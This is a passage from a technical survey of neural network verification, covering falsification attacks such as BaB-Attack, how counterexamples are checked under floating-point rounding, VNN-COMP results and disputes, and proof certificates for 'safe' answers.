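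The bottom-up search starts from one near-miss, keeps most of its pattern, and frees the ReLUs whose states vary across the pool. For example, if it frees each ReLU whose less common state occurs in at least 30% of the pool, a search from A frees ReLUs 3 and 5 and keeps ReLU 4 on. Gurobi then finds the lowest margin over the four resulting patterns. This is called a large neighbourhood search because it can change many ReLUs at once. Running PGD again from a near-miss did not help, since PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised it.

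Both techniques fail if the near-misses share a feature that every counterexample lacks. In this example, neither can find a counterexample if all of them have ReLU 6 off. Lowering the threshold for diving makes each integer program smaller but increases this risk.

In the experiments, diving fixed only the ReLUs on which the whole pool agreed, and the threshold for freeing a ReLU was zero. Taken literally, that threshold frees every ReLU, so the rule is presumably meant to free any ReLU with at least one disagreement. The bottom-up search then covers the same patterns whichever near-miss it starts from. In the example, it frees ReLUs 3, 4 and 5 and searches the eight patterns that diving leaves open when the beam search adds no constraints.

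### How the hard instances were chosen

Zhang and colleagues started with all 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 for each of eight image classifiers. They attacked every correctly classified image with two versions of PGD, each using 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, and with AutoAttack. They then ran the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN on the images that no attack could break, and counted those it could not prove robust as hard instances.

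Two of the networks, which their developers had trained to be easy to verify, had only one hard instance between them. The other six had 3,200, or about 7% of the correctly classified images:

| Network | Radius | Proved robust | Broken by standard attacks | Hard instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 8,171 | 1,576 | 47 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 6,746 | 2,271 | 616 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 4,748 | 1,664 | 151 |
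| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 4,965 | 1,643 | 265 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 4,435 | 2,069 | 914 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 900 | 4,207 | 1,207 |

All six networks are small, with two convolutional layers. Network F is the only one that had ordinary training without adversarial examples. It had the most hard instances because alpha-beta-CROWN proved so few of its images robust.

### Results in 2022

BaB-Attack and the integer-programming attack each had eight processor cores and up to an hour per image. To make the comparison fairer, the team gave the integer-programming attack tight neuron bounds from alpha-beta-CROWN's bounding method. The average times below cover only the images on which each attack succeeded.

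| Network | Hard instances | Integer programming: falsified | Average time | BaB-Attack: falsified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |
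| Total | 3,200 | 56 | | 88 | |

BaB-Attack falsified 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, or 2.75%, and integer programming falsified 56. BaB-Attack's average time was 9 to 18 times shorter than integer programming's on every network except A. BaB-Attack used a graphics processor, so the times measure how long a user would wait rather than how efficiently each method uses the same hardware.

The averages exclude unsuccessful runs, which may take most of the computing time. If all 3,112 of them had lasted the full hour, each counterexample would have taken an average of about 35 hours to find. The real figure was probably lower, since Zhang and colleagues say that their attack usually stops well before the limit. Even so, they recommend it only after simpler attacks have failed.

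The extra counterexamples only slightly change the overall estimate of a network's robustness. On network B, the standard attacks failed on 73.6% of test images, and the verifier proved 67.5% robust. The 32 new counterexamples lower the first figure to 73.3%. On network A, the search found counterexamples for 20 of the 47 undecided images, a much larger share than on network B.

### Comparison with other attacks

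The team tried six more attacks on the same 3,200 images, giving some of them larger budgets than usual. Three found no counterexamples: FAB, which searches along the boundary between labels, and two variants of FGSM, one with momentum and one that transforms the image at random. A stronger configuration of AutoAttack falsified two images, and so did Distributional Attack, another gradient method. Square Attack, which uses no gradients and makes random changes to square patches of the image, falsified seven.

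These results clearly favour searching activation patterns, but they depend partly on how the images were selected. Every image had already survived two large PGD attacks and AutoAttack, so similar attacks were unlikely to succeed. Square Attack differs more from PGD, but it ran for only 8 to 12 seconds per image on average. Giving each attack an hour would show how much of BaB-Attack's advantage comes from running time.

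### Which part of BaB-Attack matters most

An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to measure their effect, used 20 hard instances on network A and all 616 on network B.

| Version | Falsified on A (of 20) | Falsified on B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by lower bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided beam search and neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
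| All three | 20 | 32 |

Choosing subproblems by their lower bounds helps, since choosing them at random halves the number of successes on A. On B, the neighbourhood search matters far more than the other parts. It raises the number of successes from 6 to 31, and adding diving then gains only one more.

On B, most counterexamples seem to have activation patterns close to those of near-misses that PGD can find. PGD may miss these counterexamples because reaching them requires several ReLUs to switch together. The study did not test the neighbourhood search alone, so it is unclear how much the beam search adds to it. If the neighbourhood search does nearly as well alone, a simpler attack that needs only PGD and an integer-programming solver could find most of the same violations.

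### What the unresolved cases mean

BaB-Attack left 3,112 of the hard instances unresolved. The attack may have missed counterexamples in some of these instances, and others may have none, so the failures don't show that the networks are robust on those images or that the attack is weak.

BaB-Attack found counterexamples for 88 of the 3,200 hard instances, but the share of violated instances it finds is unknown. If it finds half of them, 176 instances were violated, and if it finds 5%, 1,760 were. On images that no attack could break, BaB-Attack reached lower margins than the standard attacks on the four networks the team plotted. This shows that it searches more effectively, but a low positive margin doesn't establish whether a query is safe or violated.

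Measuring the success rate requires queries that are hard to falsify but known to be violated. Zhou and colleagues created such queries by planting counterexamples. The 2025 verification competition included a benchmark based on their work, and every query in that benchmark is violated, according to Kaulen and colleagues. Planted violations may differ from those that arise in ordinary training, but if a pattern search found most of them, its failure to find a counterexample for another query would be stronger evidence of safety.

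### Progress since 2022

Whether an instance is hard depends on the tools and the time limit. The two networks that Zhang and colleagues dropped from their comparison had been test cases for integer programming in 2019. By 2022, better verifiers had settled almost every image that attacks could not break.

Later verifiers have further reduced the number of hard instances. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) adds linear constraints, inferred during branch and bound, to tighten the relaxation. On CNN-A-Adv, a small adversarially trained network, the share of images the method proved robust came close to the upper limit set by attacks. Networks C, D and E come from the same collection of models, so many of their hard instances may also have been safe.

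Newer attacks are designed to use information about activation patterns without solving a linear or integer program at every step. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) modifies the gradient search to also favour pattern changes that should lower the objective. This addresses the case where a ReLU is off and passes no gradient.

Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, replaced the linear programs in their earlier walk through regions with gradient steps. One version estimates the distance to the next region and lengthens steps that are too short to reach it. They compared the methods on networks with 10 to 1,000 inputs and two to eight hidden layers, allowing two hours per run. Solving linear programs worked best only on the smallest networks, and gradient steps did better as the networks grew. All the networks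 had random, untrained weights, and the task was to find the highest output, so the results may not carry over to hard verification queries. Still, they suggest that on large networks, visiting many regions quickly is more useful than solving each one exactly.

Verifiers have also adopted the methods from 2022. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, 2024) reports that DeepSoI now works with every piecewise-linear activation function that Marabou supports. Zhang and colleagues integrated BaB-Attack into alpha-beta-CROWN. The tool's description, reproduced in the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, does not list BaB-Attack among its main techniques, but it does list integer programming with tight neuron bounds for smaller networks.

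## When a returned counterexample counts as real

Every search described so far proposes an input that someone must then check. For most counterexamples, it is enough to run the network once and look at the sign of the margin. The check is harder when the margin is close to zero, or when the verifier worked on a different version of the network from the one in use.

### The check step by step

When a verifier finds a violation, it returns its verdict, a value for every network input, and usually the outputs it computed. A checker then takes four steps.

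1. Read the input values and confirm that there is one for every coordinate.
2. Test whether they satisfy the query's input constraints.
3. Run the original model file on them in a reference program. The verification competition uses onnxruntime, a standard program for running ONNX files.
4. Put the inputs and the newly computed outputs into the specification. The counterexample is real if they satisfy every inequality in at least one of the alternatives that describe a violation.

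The checker recomputes the outputs because the tool may have computed its values on other hardware or with a converted copy of the network. A faulty tool could also pair a harmless input with outputs that the network never produces. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some tools left out the outputs or gave values that differed from onnxruntime's. The rules were ambiguous on this point, so the organisers discarded all the reported outputs and used only the inputs.

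*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the specification format, defines a satisfying answer as a set of input values alone. Running the models on those inputs determines every other value.

### How rounding can change the sign

Computers normally run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart between 0.5 and 1, and about 0.00000095 apart between 8 and 16.

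Because of rounding, the result of a sum can depend on the order in which its terms are added. Continental (2026) gives an example with 64-bit numbers, which have 53 significant binary digits. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then adding 1 again gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 1s first gives the correct answer, 2⁵³ + 2. CPUs and GPUs often add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

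In the unsafe example network, the margin is 1.08 − 2x for x between 0.2 and 0.6, so at x = 0.5400001 it is exactly −0.0000002. The largest possible rounding errors of the 32-bit operations add up to about 0.00000035, which is enough to change the sign. In this case the computed margin stays negative. It is −0.00000024 if the output constant is added first and −0.00000022 if it is added last.

The order of addition does matter at the largest 32-bit number below 0.54, which is about 0.53999996. The exact margin is about 0.00000008, so the property holds. Adding the constant last gives a margin of 0.000000015, which is also positive. Adding it first gives exactly zero, which counts as a violation, so two correct programs can disagree about this input.

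Rounding errors usually stay small in a ReLU network, but other activation functions can magnify them. The sign function in the competition's traffic-sign classifiers jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. If a neuron's input is very close to zero, a rounding error can flip its output and greatly change the final scores.

### Inputs just outside the allowed set

Suppose a query allows a coordinate to be at most 0.1. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so an attack that moves the coordinate to its upper limit returns a value slightly above 0.1. A checker that compares this value with 0.1 in higher precision will reject the counterexample.

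The rejection is strictly correct, because the input is not in the allowed set. The verifier can avoid the problem by replacing the value with the next lower 32-bit number and running the network again. If the violation disappears after this change of less than 0.00000001, it was too close to the boundary to rely on. Adjusting the input is better than letting the checker accept inputs outside the set, since the property does not cover them.

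### Ties and strict inequalities

At x = 0.54, the exact margin of the example network is zero. This violates a property that requires a positive margin, but not one that requires only a nonnegative margin. In exact arithmetic, these two properties differ only at x = 0.54 and x = 0.66. Ties are more common in floating-point arithmetic because rounding can make two different scores equal, as in the calculation above.

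The checker should use the comparison in the specification rather than the tool's own rule for ties. A tie counts as a violation if the file describes the violation as Y₀ ≤ Y₁, but not if it uses Y₀ < Y₁. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the comparison also follows the rules of the model's number type.

The SAT ReLU benchmark requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1 and checks this with a second output that must be at most zero. A solver that returns 0.9999999 instead of 1 has probably found the right assignment but can still fail the check. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 and rerunning the network fixes this.

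### Images that no file can store

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while a robustness query usually allows every real number in a range. A counterexample may therefore be an image that no 8-bit file can represent.

Suppose the example network's input is a single pixel, stored as an integer k and scaled as x = 2k/255 − 1. The counterexample x = 0.5400001 corresponds to k = 196.35. Rounding down to 196 gives a margin of 0.005, so the violation disappears. Rounding up to 197 gives a margin of −0.010, which is still a violation. The violating interval contains 15 stored values, from 197 to 211.

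An image with thousands of pixels can be rounded in too many ways to try them all, and some of those ways leave the allowed set. For example, a radius of 0.3, which is common for MNIST, equals 76.5 steps of 1/255, so a pixel at the limit must be rounded towards its original value.

The unrounded image is still a real counterexample to the query as written. Whether it matters depends on how the system receives images. If the system reads only 8-bit files, the counterexample rules out a proof over all real values but doesn't show that any file causes an error. VNN-LIB 2.0 requires the returned values to have the declared type, so if a model takes whole-number pixels directly, any valid counterexample is an image that a file can store.

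Other benchmarks have the same problem. In safeNLP, the allowed set is the smallest box containing the numerical representations of several versions of a sentence, so a violating point may not represent any sentence. MetaRoom takes the range of each pixel value as a camera moves slightly, then lets all 5,376 values vary independently within those ranges, so a violating image may not match any camera position.

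Afzal, Gupta and Akshay (2025) argue that existing work often ignores whether a counterexample is genuine. An input can violate the specification even though an expert in the field would not consider it a failure. It is usually better to improve the query than to have a checker reject such inputs, because the checker would be applying a condition that the verifier was never given. For example, the competition's distribution-shift benchmark puts an image generator in front of the classifier. The verifier searches over the generator's settings, so every counterexample corresponds to an image the generator can produce.

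### Different preprocessing and converted models

A counterexample can pass every step of the check and still not cause a failure in the deployed system. Suppose the system scales a stored pixel value k as k/255 instead of 2k/255 − 1. The stored value 197 then becomes x = 0.773, where the example network's margin is 0.225 and the property holds. The system instead violates the property at stored values from 138 to 168. Running the saved image through the complete system would reveal the mismatch, and including the scaling as a layer in the model file would prevent it.

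The verifier may also convert the network before analysing it. According to Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, the verifier nnenum replaced max-pooling layers, which return the largest of several values, with ReLU layers. One way to do this for two values is

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

The two sides are equal in exact arithmetic but not always in 32-bit arithmetic. If a = 0.00000001 and b = −1, the left side is 0.00000001, but the right side is zero because a − b rounds to 1. A mistake in the conversion could cause a much larger difference.

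If the input violates the property in the converted model but not in the original, it is not a counterexample, and the verifier should continue searching. Properties about several networks also require conversion, because the first version of VNN-LIB allows only one network per query, so users have had to merge the networks into one file. Roy and colleagues object that nobody deploys this merged file. Their new version of VNN-LIB lets a query refer to several model files directly.

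### Tolerances and clear violations

To allow for rounding, a checker can accept an input as a counterexample if its computed margin is at most a small positive tolerance τ. This prevents the checker from rejecting a true violation because of a rounding difference, but it can also make the checker accept inputs that satisfy the property. For instance, changing the example network's output constant to 0.3200005 gives a safe network with a smallest margin of 0.0000005, but with τ = 0.000001 the checker still accepts x = 0.6 as a counterexample.

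Under the opposite rule, the checker accepts a counterexample only if its computed margin is −τ or less. If τ is larger than the greatest possible rounding error, every accepted input is a violation in exact arithmetic. For the violation to also appear under every order of addition, τ must be more than twice that error, because two computations can err in opposite directions. At x = 0.5400001, twice the error is about 0.0000007. However, the checker rejects true violations with negative margins very close to zero.

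The table compares these rules with exact arithmetic, using τ = 0.000001.

| Input | Exact margin | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit, no tolerance | 32-bit, tolerance τ | 32-bit, clear violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.6 | −0.12 | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| x = 0.5400001 | −0.0000002 | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Largest 32-bit number below 0.54 | 0.00000008 | rejected | depends on order | accepted | rejected |
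| x = 0.6, constant 0.3200005 | 0.0000005 | rejected | rejected | accepted | rejected |

A falsifier can often meet the stricter rule with little extra work by continuing to reduce the margin after it first reaches zero. From x = 0.5400001, one more step of 0.01 lowers the margin to about −0.02. In the quick-start example for alabsystems' *ny*, a research verifier, the tool searches for an input where |x| exceeds 0.5. It returns about 0.508, which is over the limit by far more than any rounding error. It also runs every counterexample through the model before reporting it.

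Some violations cannot be made clearer by further searching. For example, if the lowest margin in the allowed set is −0.0000002, no input is a clear violation at τ = 0.000001. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples in which the wrong label scores only slightly higher than the correct one. These show why τ should be no larger than needed to allow for rounding error.

### Exact arithmetic

Exact arithmetic can decide such cases for ReLU networks. Every 32-bit number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, and running a ReLU network requires only addition, multiplication and comparison. A program that works with fractions can therefore compute the margin without rounding. The fractions get longer with each layer, but checking a counterexample takes only one run.

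A program can also track an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value. If the whole interval is negative, the violation is certain in exact arithmetic. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* proposes JET, a solver that accounts for rounding errors on a graphics processor.

However, the deployed system may not compute the exact margin. In Continental's example, interval arithmetic on (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the single value 2⁵³ + 2. This is correct, but it does not include 2⁵³, which the machine produces if it adds the numbers in another order. An input can therefore be a counterexample to the mathematical network but harmless on a particular machine, or the other way round.

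A query should state whether it is about the network as a function on real numbers or about the running system, which uses floating-point arithmetic. VNN-LIB 1.0 has no way to state this. In version 2.0, a query can declare its numbers as float32 or as "real". Declaring them "real" lets the solver treat the network as a function on real numbers, and the user accepts that the result may not apply to the running system. Exact arithmetic is the right way to check a counterexample to a "real" query.

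Declaring float32 still doesn't settle every case. Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that common model formats hide numerical optimisations. When the order of operations isn't fixed, the most reliable evidence is a clear violation with τ above twice the largest rounding error, because it doesn't depend on the order a machine uses.

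### The competition's rules

According to Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, the organisers settled disagreements between tools by majority vote in 2021. A tool that alone found a difficult violation could therefore lose to several tools that had missed it. Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to provide a concrete input in a standard file format. If tools disagree and the input is not valid, the claim counts as wrong.

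The 2025 rules, described by Kaulen and colleagues, give 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer (−100 in 2022). Reporting a doubtful counterexample therefore raises the expected score only if the probability that it will count as correct is above 150/160, or about 94%. Below that threshold, a tool should look for a clearer violation or answer "unknown".

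Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced that the 2026 competition would broadly follow the procedures of the previous years.

### Disputed counterexamples

The winning tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, lost points in 2022 because the submitted version did not save the counterexample for a violation it reported. Müller and colleagues recorded the answer as correct despite the penalty. The tool's developers fixed the problem in a later version.

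In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that some inputs in the 2025 competition violated the property on one machine but not on another. A counterexample that a tool had checked correctly could still fail on the organisers' computer. Kaulen and colleagues, who had not seen this in earlier competitions, published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a tolerance of 0.000001.

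The tolerance greatly increased the number of answers counted as wrong in the regular track:

| Tool | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

A tolerance makes counterexamples easier to accept, and accepting one tool's counterexample makes every "safe" answer to the same query wrong. Each tool was credited with the same number of violations in both sets of results, and the number of credited "safe" answers fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rose.

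Some of those "safe" answers may have been right, because a margin between zero and 0.000001 satisfies the property. Others may have been wrong because rounding on the organisers' machine hid a true violation. The totals do not separate these cases, and SobolBox does not prove its "safe" answers.

The ranking changed little. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and alpha-beta-CROWN won under both rules. Kaulen and colleagues called for a discussion of how future competitions should handle such cases, and suggested research on finding counterexamples that stay valid on different hardware.

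The organisers need the original input to apply whichever rule they choose. *ny*'s developers acknowledge that their older measurements on the 2025 benchmarks kept no counterexamples, so those results do not show that the organisers would have accepted every violation. Saving the input at full precision, together with the model file and the version of the program that ran it, lets others repeat the check under a different rule.

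## Counterexamples that refute a claimed proof

A verifier's "safe" result means that no allowed input violates the property, so a single violating input proves the result wrong. If ten verifiers returned "safe" for the unsafe example network, running the network on x = 0.6 would give a margin of −0.12 and refute all ten. Falsifiers are therefore useful for testing verifiers as well as networks.

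### One counterexample against several proofs

When verifiers disagree, the majority, which the competition trusted in 2021, can be wrong because verifiers often share code and several can make the same mistake. Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, for example, both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library. Checking a counterexample requires only the original network and the specification, and a valid one refutes the claimed proof however many tools disagree with it.

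The 2026 competition made the test for a valid counterexample stricter. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers now allow no tolerance on the input constraints and run every network in a fixed software environment on a CPU. A counterexample refutes other tools' "safe" answers only if the computed outputs also match the specification exactly. If the outputs miss it by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't refute the "safe" answers.

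Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 had incorrect results. Agate had 955, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and alpha-beta-CROWN one. These totals combine refuted "safe" answers with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs each tool produced.

A false "safe" answer can come from a programming error that makes the verifier analyse the wrong network or compute wrong bounds. It can also come from rounding in the solver, even if the rest of the code is correct. A proof can also be right about the network as a mathematical function but wrong about the program that runs it, because that program rounds too. A verifier with correct code and exact arithmetic can still make this last error unless it accounts for rounding in the deployed program.

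### Planted counterexamples and programming errors

The 2023 competition included a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. Marabou answered "safe" on every query in this set, but Zhou and colleagues report that these proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Comparing the tools' answers could not reveal this, because no tool found a counterexample.

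The 206 planted counterexamples described earlier expose such errors. Zhou and colleagues hid them from strong attacks because an easily found violation would end a verifier's run before the proof search started. Each network also comes with ten ordinary queries, so developers cannot assume that every query is violated.

The team tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT with two splitting methods each, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 versions. The table shows how many violated queries each one declared safe on the three types of network where errors occurred. (Tanh is an S-shaped activation function.)

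| Verifier | Average pooling, 20 queries | Tanh, 18 queries | Vision transformer, 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN, neuron splits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| alpha-beta-CROWN, input splits | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, neuron splits | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, input splits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou 2023 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

Alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because of a bug in the auto_LiRPA library. An average pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the average of the values in each window. The library was correct only if the window moved by exactly its own width each time. In the test networks the window moved by a different amount, and the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. A majority vote among these two tools and PyRAT would have favoured the wrong answer on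 several queries.

Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool used Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause remains unknown.

The test can also miss a bug. On another average pooling network with ten planted counterexamples, neither alpha-beta-CROWN nor NeuralSAT gave a false "safe" answer, although both used the faulty library. A planted counterexample exposes a bug only when the verifier gets far enough to claim a proof.

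Kaulen and colleagues state openly that the competition's 2025 version of this benchmark contains only violated queries, so a developer could avoid errors on it by never answering "safe". The 2026 description says only that some queries contain planted counterexamples. SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from logical formulas, has 50 violated and 50 safe queries, all with answers known in advance.

### Exploiting rounding errors in the solver

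Someone who submits a network for certification could also try to mislead the verifier. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on integer programming. The paper's network contains a neuron that adds a very large number, subtracts it again and adds 1. The exact result is 1, and the running network computes it correctly because it adds the 1 last. If the solver adds the 1 before the large numbers cancel, rounding removes it and the result is 0. The solver then treats the neuron as always off and misses the violation.

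The team tried 8,500 combinations of settings on a small network with three different solvers. MIPVerify returned "safe" every time, even though the network always violated the property.

They then used the same neuron as a hidden switch in a handwritten-digit classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the network predict the next digit up. This change was small enough to create an adversarial example for every test image, so the correct adversarial error was 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

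In preliminary tests, the altered classifier also misled other verifiers. Neurify reported all 1,000 test images as safe. Nnenum gave a false "safe" answer on 180 of 980 images, and RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with integer programming, did so on 33 of 980. ReluVal detected the violation in the small network but could not process the classifier.

An ordinary attack would have refuted many of these answers. PGD with 40 steps found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images, and the Brendel–Bethge attack found them for more than 90%. But when Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a pattern of several pixels, both success rates fell below 3%, the same as on the original classifier. An initial attack is therefore weak protection against someone who deliberately hides a violation.

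As a defence, the team proposed changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%, but the two large numbers no longer cancelled exactly. In about half of the altered networks, this turned the switch off permanently. In the others, the switch still worked, but the verifier could detect it. On one such network, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 98.3% of test images. Certifying the altered network instead of the original covers both cases. The defence targets this attack, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

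### Proofs that fail on the running program

Rounding can also cause violations in unaltered trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested one small MNIST classifier and one small CIFAR-10 classifier. For each, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and searched for violations.

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
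2. They used MIPVerify to find the allowed change that came closest to a violation.
3. They made tiny random changes to the result and kept those that lowered the margin, until the running network gave a wrong label or the search reached its limit.

In the second step, the verifier works as a very accurate falsifier and shows where its own proof is weakest.

Jia and Rinard repeated the search for five standard ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, which gave 320 cases. They found a violation in 82:

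| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it had the most violations on both datasets. The same proof can therefore hold for one implementation and fail for another.

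The overall rate of 26% shows what an attacker who controls the input could achieve. It is not an estimate of how often certified images fail in practice, because Jia and Rinard chose the brightness that made each image as fragile as possible. Some of the proofs may also have been wrong about the exact network, since MIPVerify's solver rounds too, and the experiment does not separate these failures from those caused by rounding when the network runs.

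Looser bounds gave some protection against false proofs. CROWN, an incomplete bounding method, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. It needs a larger true margin to prove robustness than a complete verifier does, which leaves room for rounding error. However, Jia and Rinard constructed a network with specially chosen weights for which CROWN gave a false proof.

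Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed allowance for rounding error is always enough to protect a complete verifier's claims, because a network can magnify these errors by any amount. Proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, for example, may not be enough. They suggest using arithmetic that rounds conservatively and covers every error the deployed program could make. Another option is to restrict the network to coarse numerical steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error. They also ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover. PyRAT's developers now describe their tool as sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs.

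A designer can exploit differences between machines even if the verifier makes no errors. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders can get different results, as in the earlier example with 2⁵³. The designer can use this difference to build a network that classifies correctly on one machine and swaps its labels on another. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic will certify this network, and the proof will be correct for the mathematical function. A counterexample from the second machine refutes only the claim that the deployed system is safe.

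The fixed environment in the 2026 competition makes each check repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

### When no counterexample is known

A false "safe" answer goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. For example, Vibecheck came second in 2026 after its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It proved 1,947 queries safe in the regular track and had no incorrect results, which is strong evidence that it works well. But its score would not reflect an error on a query that no tool could falsify.

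The most advanced results are the hardest to test by searching for counterexamples. On a 2026 benchmark of image classifiers chosen to be difficult to verify, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 27 of 60 queries safe and Vibecheck proved 22, so alpha-beta-CROWN proved at least five that Vibecheck did not. When no other tool can reproduce a proof, failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence that the proof is correct, because violations on such queries may be equally hard to find.

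Testing the verifier's intermediate bounds can reveal some errors even when the property holds. ACT compares the range it computes for each neuron with the values that occur when the network runs on sample inputs. In the safe example network, the input of ReLU(x − 0.2) can be as high as 0.8. If a bug gave an upper limit of 0.5, running the network on x = 0.9 would produce 0.7 and expose the bug, although x = 0.9 does not violate the property. The test can miss a wrong bound if none of the samples reach the values that the bound excludes.

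### Proofs that a separate program can check

A proof certificate, the tree of splits and multipliers described in the first section, lets a user check a "safe" answer without knowing the correct answer in advance. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that developers then only have to prove a small checker correct, rather than a large, heavily optimised verifier.

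A certificate also exposes rounding errors in the solver. Isac and colleagues (2022) explain that if rounding led the verifier to a false contradiction, the check of that leaf fails and the user gets a warning. The checker itself is less prone to rounding errors because it uses no division. A failed check leaves the query open but does not prove that a violation exists.

The main drawback is the size of the proofs. To shrink them, the 2025 method of Isac and colleagues first traces which stored facts, such as tighter neuron bounds, each contradiction depends on and discards the rest. It then looks for contradictions that hold even without some of the remaining facts. In their toy example, the known bounds limit an expression that should equal zero to at most −2. Without one of the stored facts, the limit rises to −1, which is still below zero, so the proof does not need that fact.

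The table shows averages per query on three competition benchmarks. Verification time includes producing the proof.

| Benchmark | Proof entries, before → after | Checking time, before → after | Verification time, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control systems) | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s | 87 s → 93 s |
| CORA (image classification) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 s → 266 s | 1,278 s → 1,583 s |
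| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 14.7 s → 14.9 s |

On CORA, minimisation added about five minutes to verification but saved almost 23 minutes of checking. On ACAS Xu, discarding unused facts stopped Marabou from running out of memory and raised the number of queries it proved safe from 82 to 107. These comparisons do not show the full overhead of certificates, because the baseline also produced them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a verifier must switch off any optimisation that its proof format does not support, which slows it down further.

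Few verifiers can produce certificates. Marabou is the main example, but its proof-producing version could reasonably handle only four competition benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. NeuralSAT's developers have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for "safe" answers as a long-term goal for the competition.

Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program, so it raised the same doubts about bugs and rounding as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that the checking method is correct. An earlier version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), lets users gain reliability by using slower, verified data structures or save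 time by accepting parts of a proof unchecked.

Even a perfect proof checker can only confirm that a proof follows from the equations it receives. If the verifier encodes a pooling layer incorrectly, the proof may be valid for the wrong network. The equations also describe exact arithmetic, so a proof would not have ruled out the violations that Jia and Rinard found in running programs. A counterexample can expose both kinds of error because it is checked by running the original network.

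## How the work divides between falsifier and verifier

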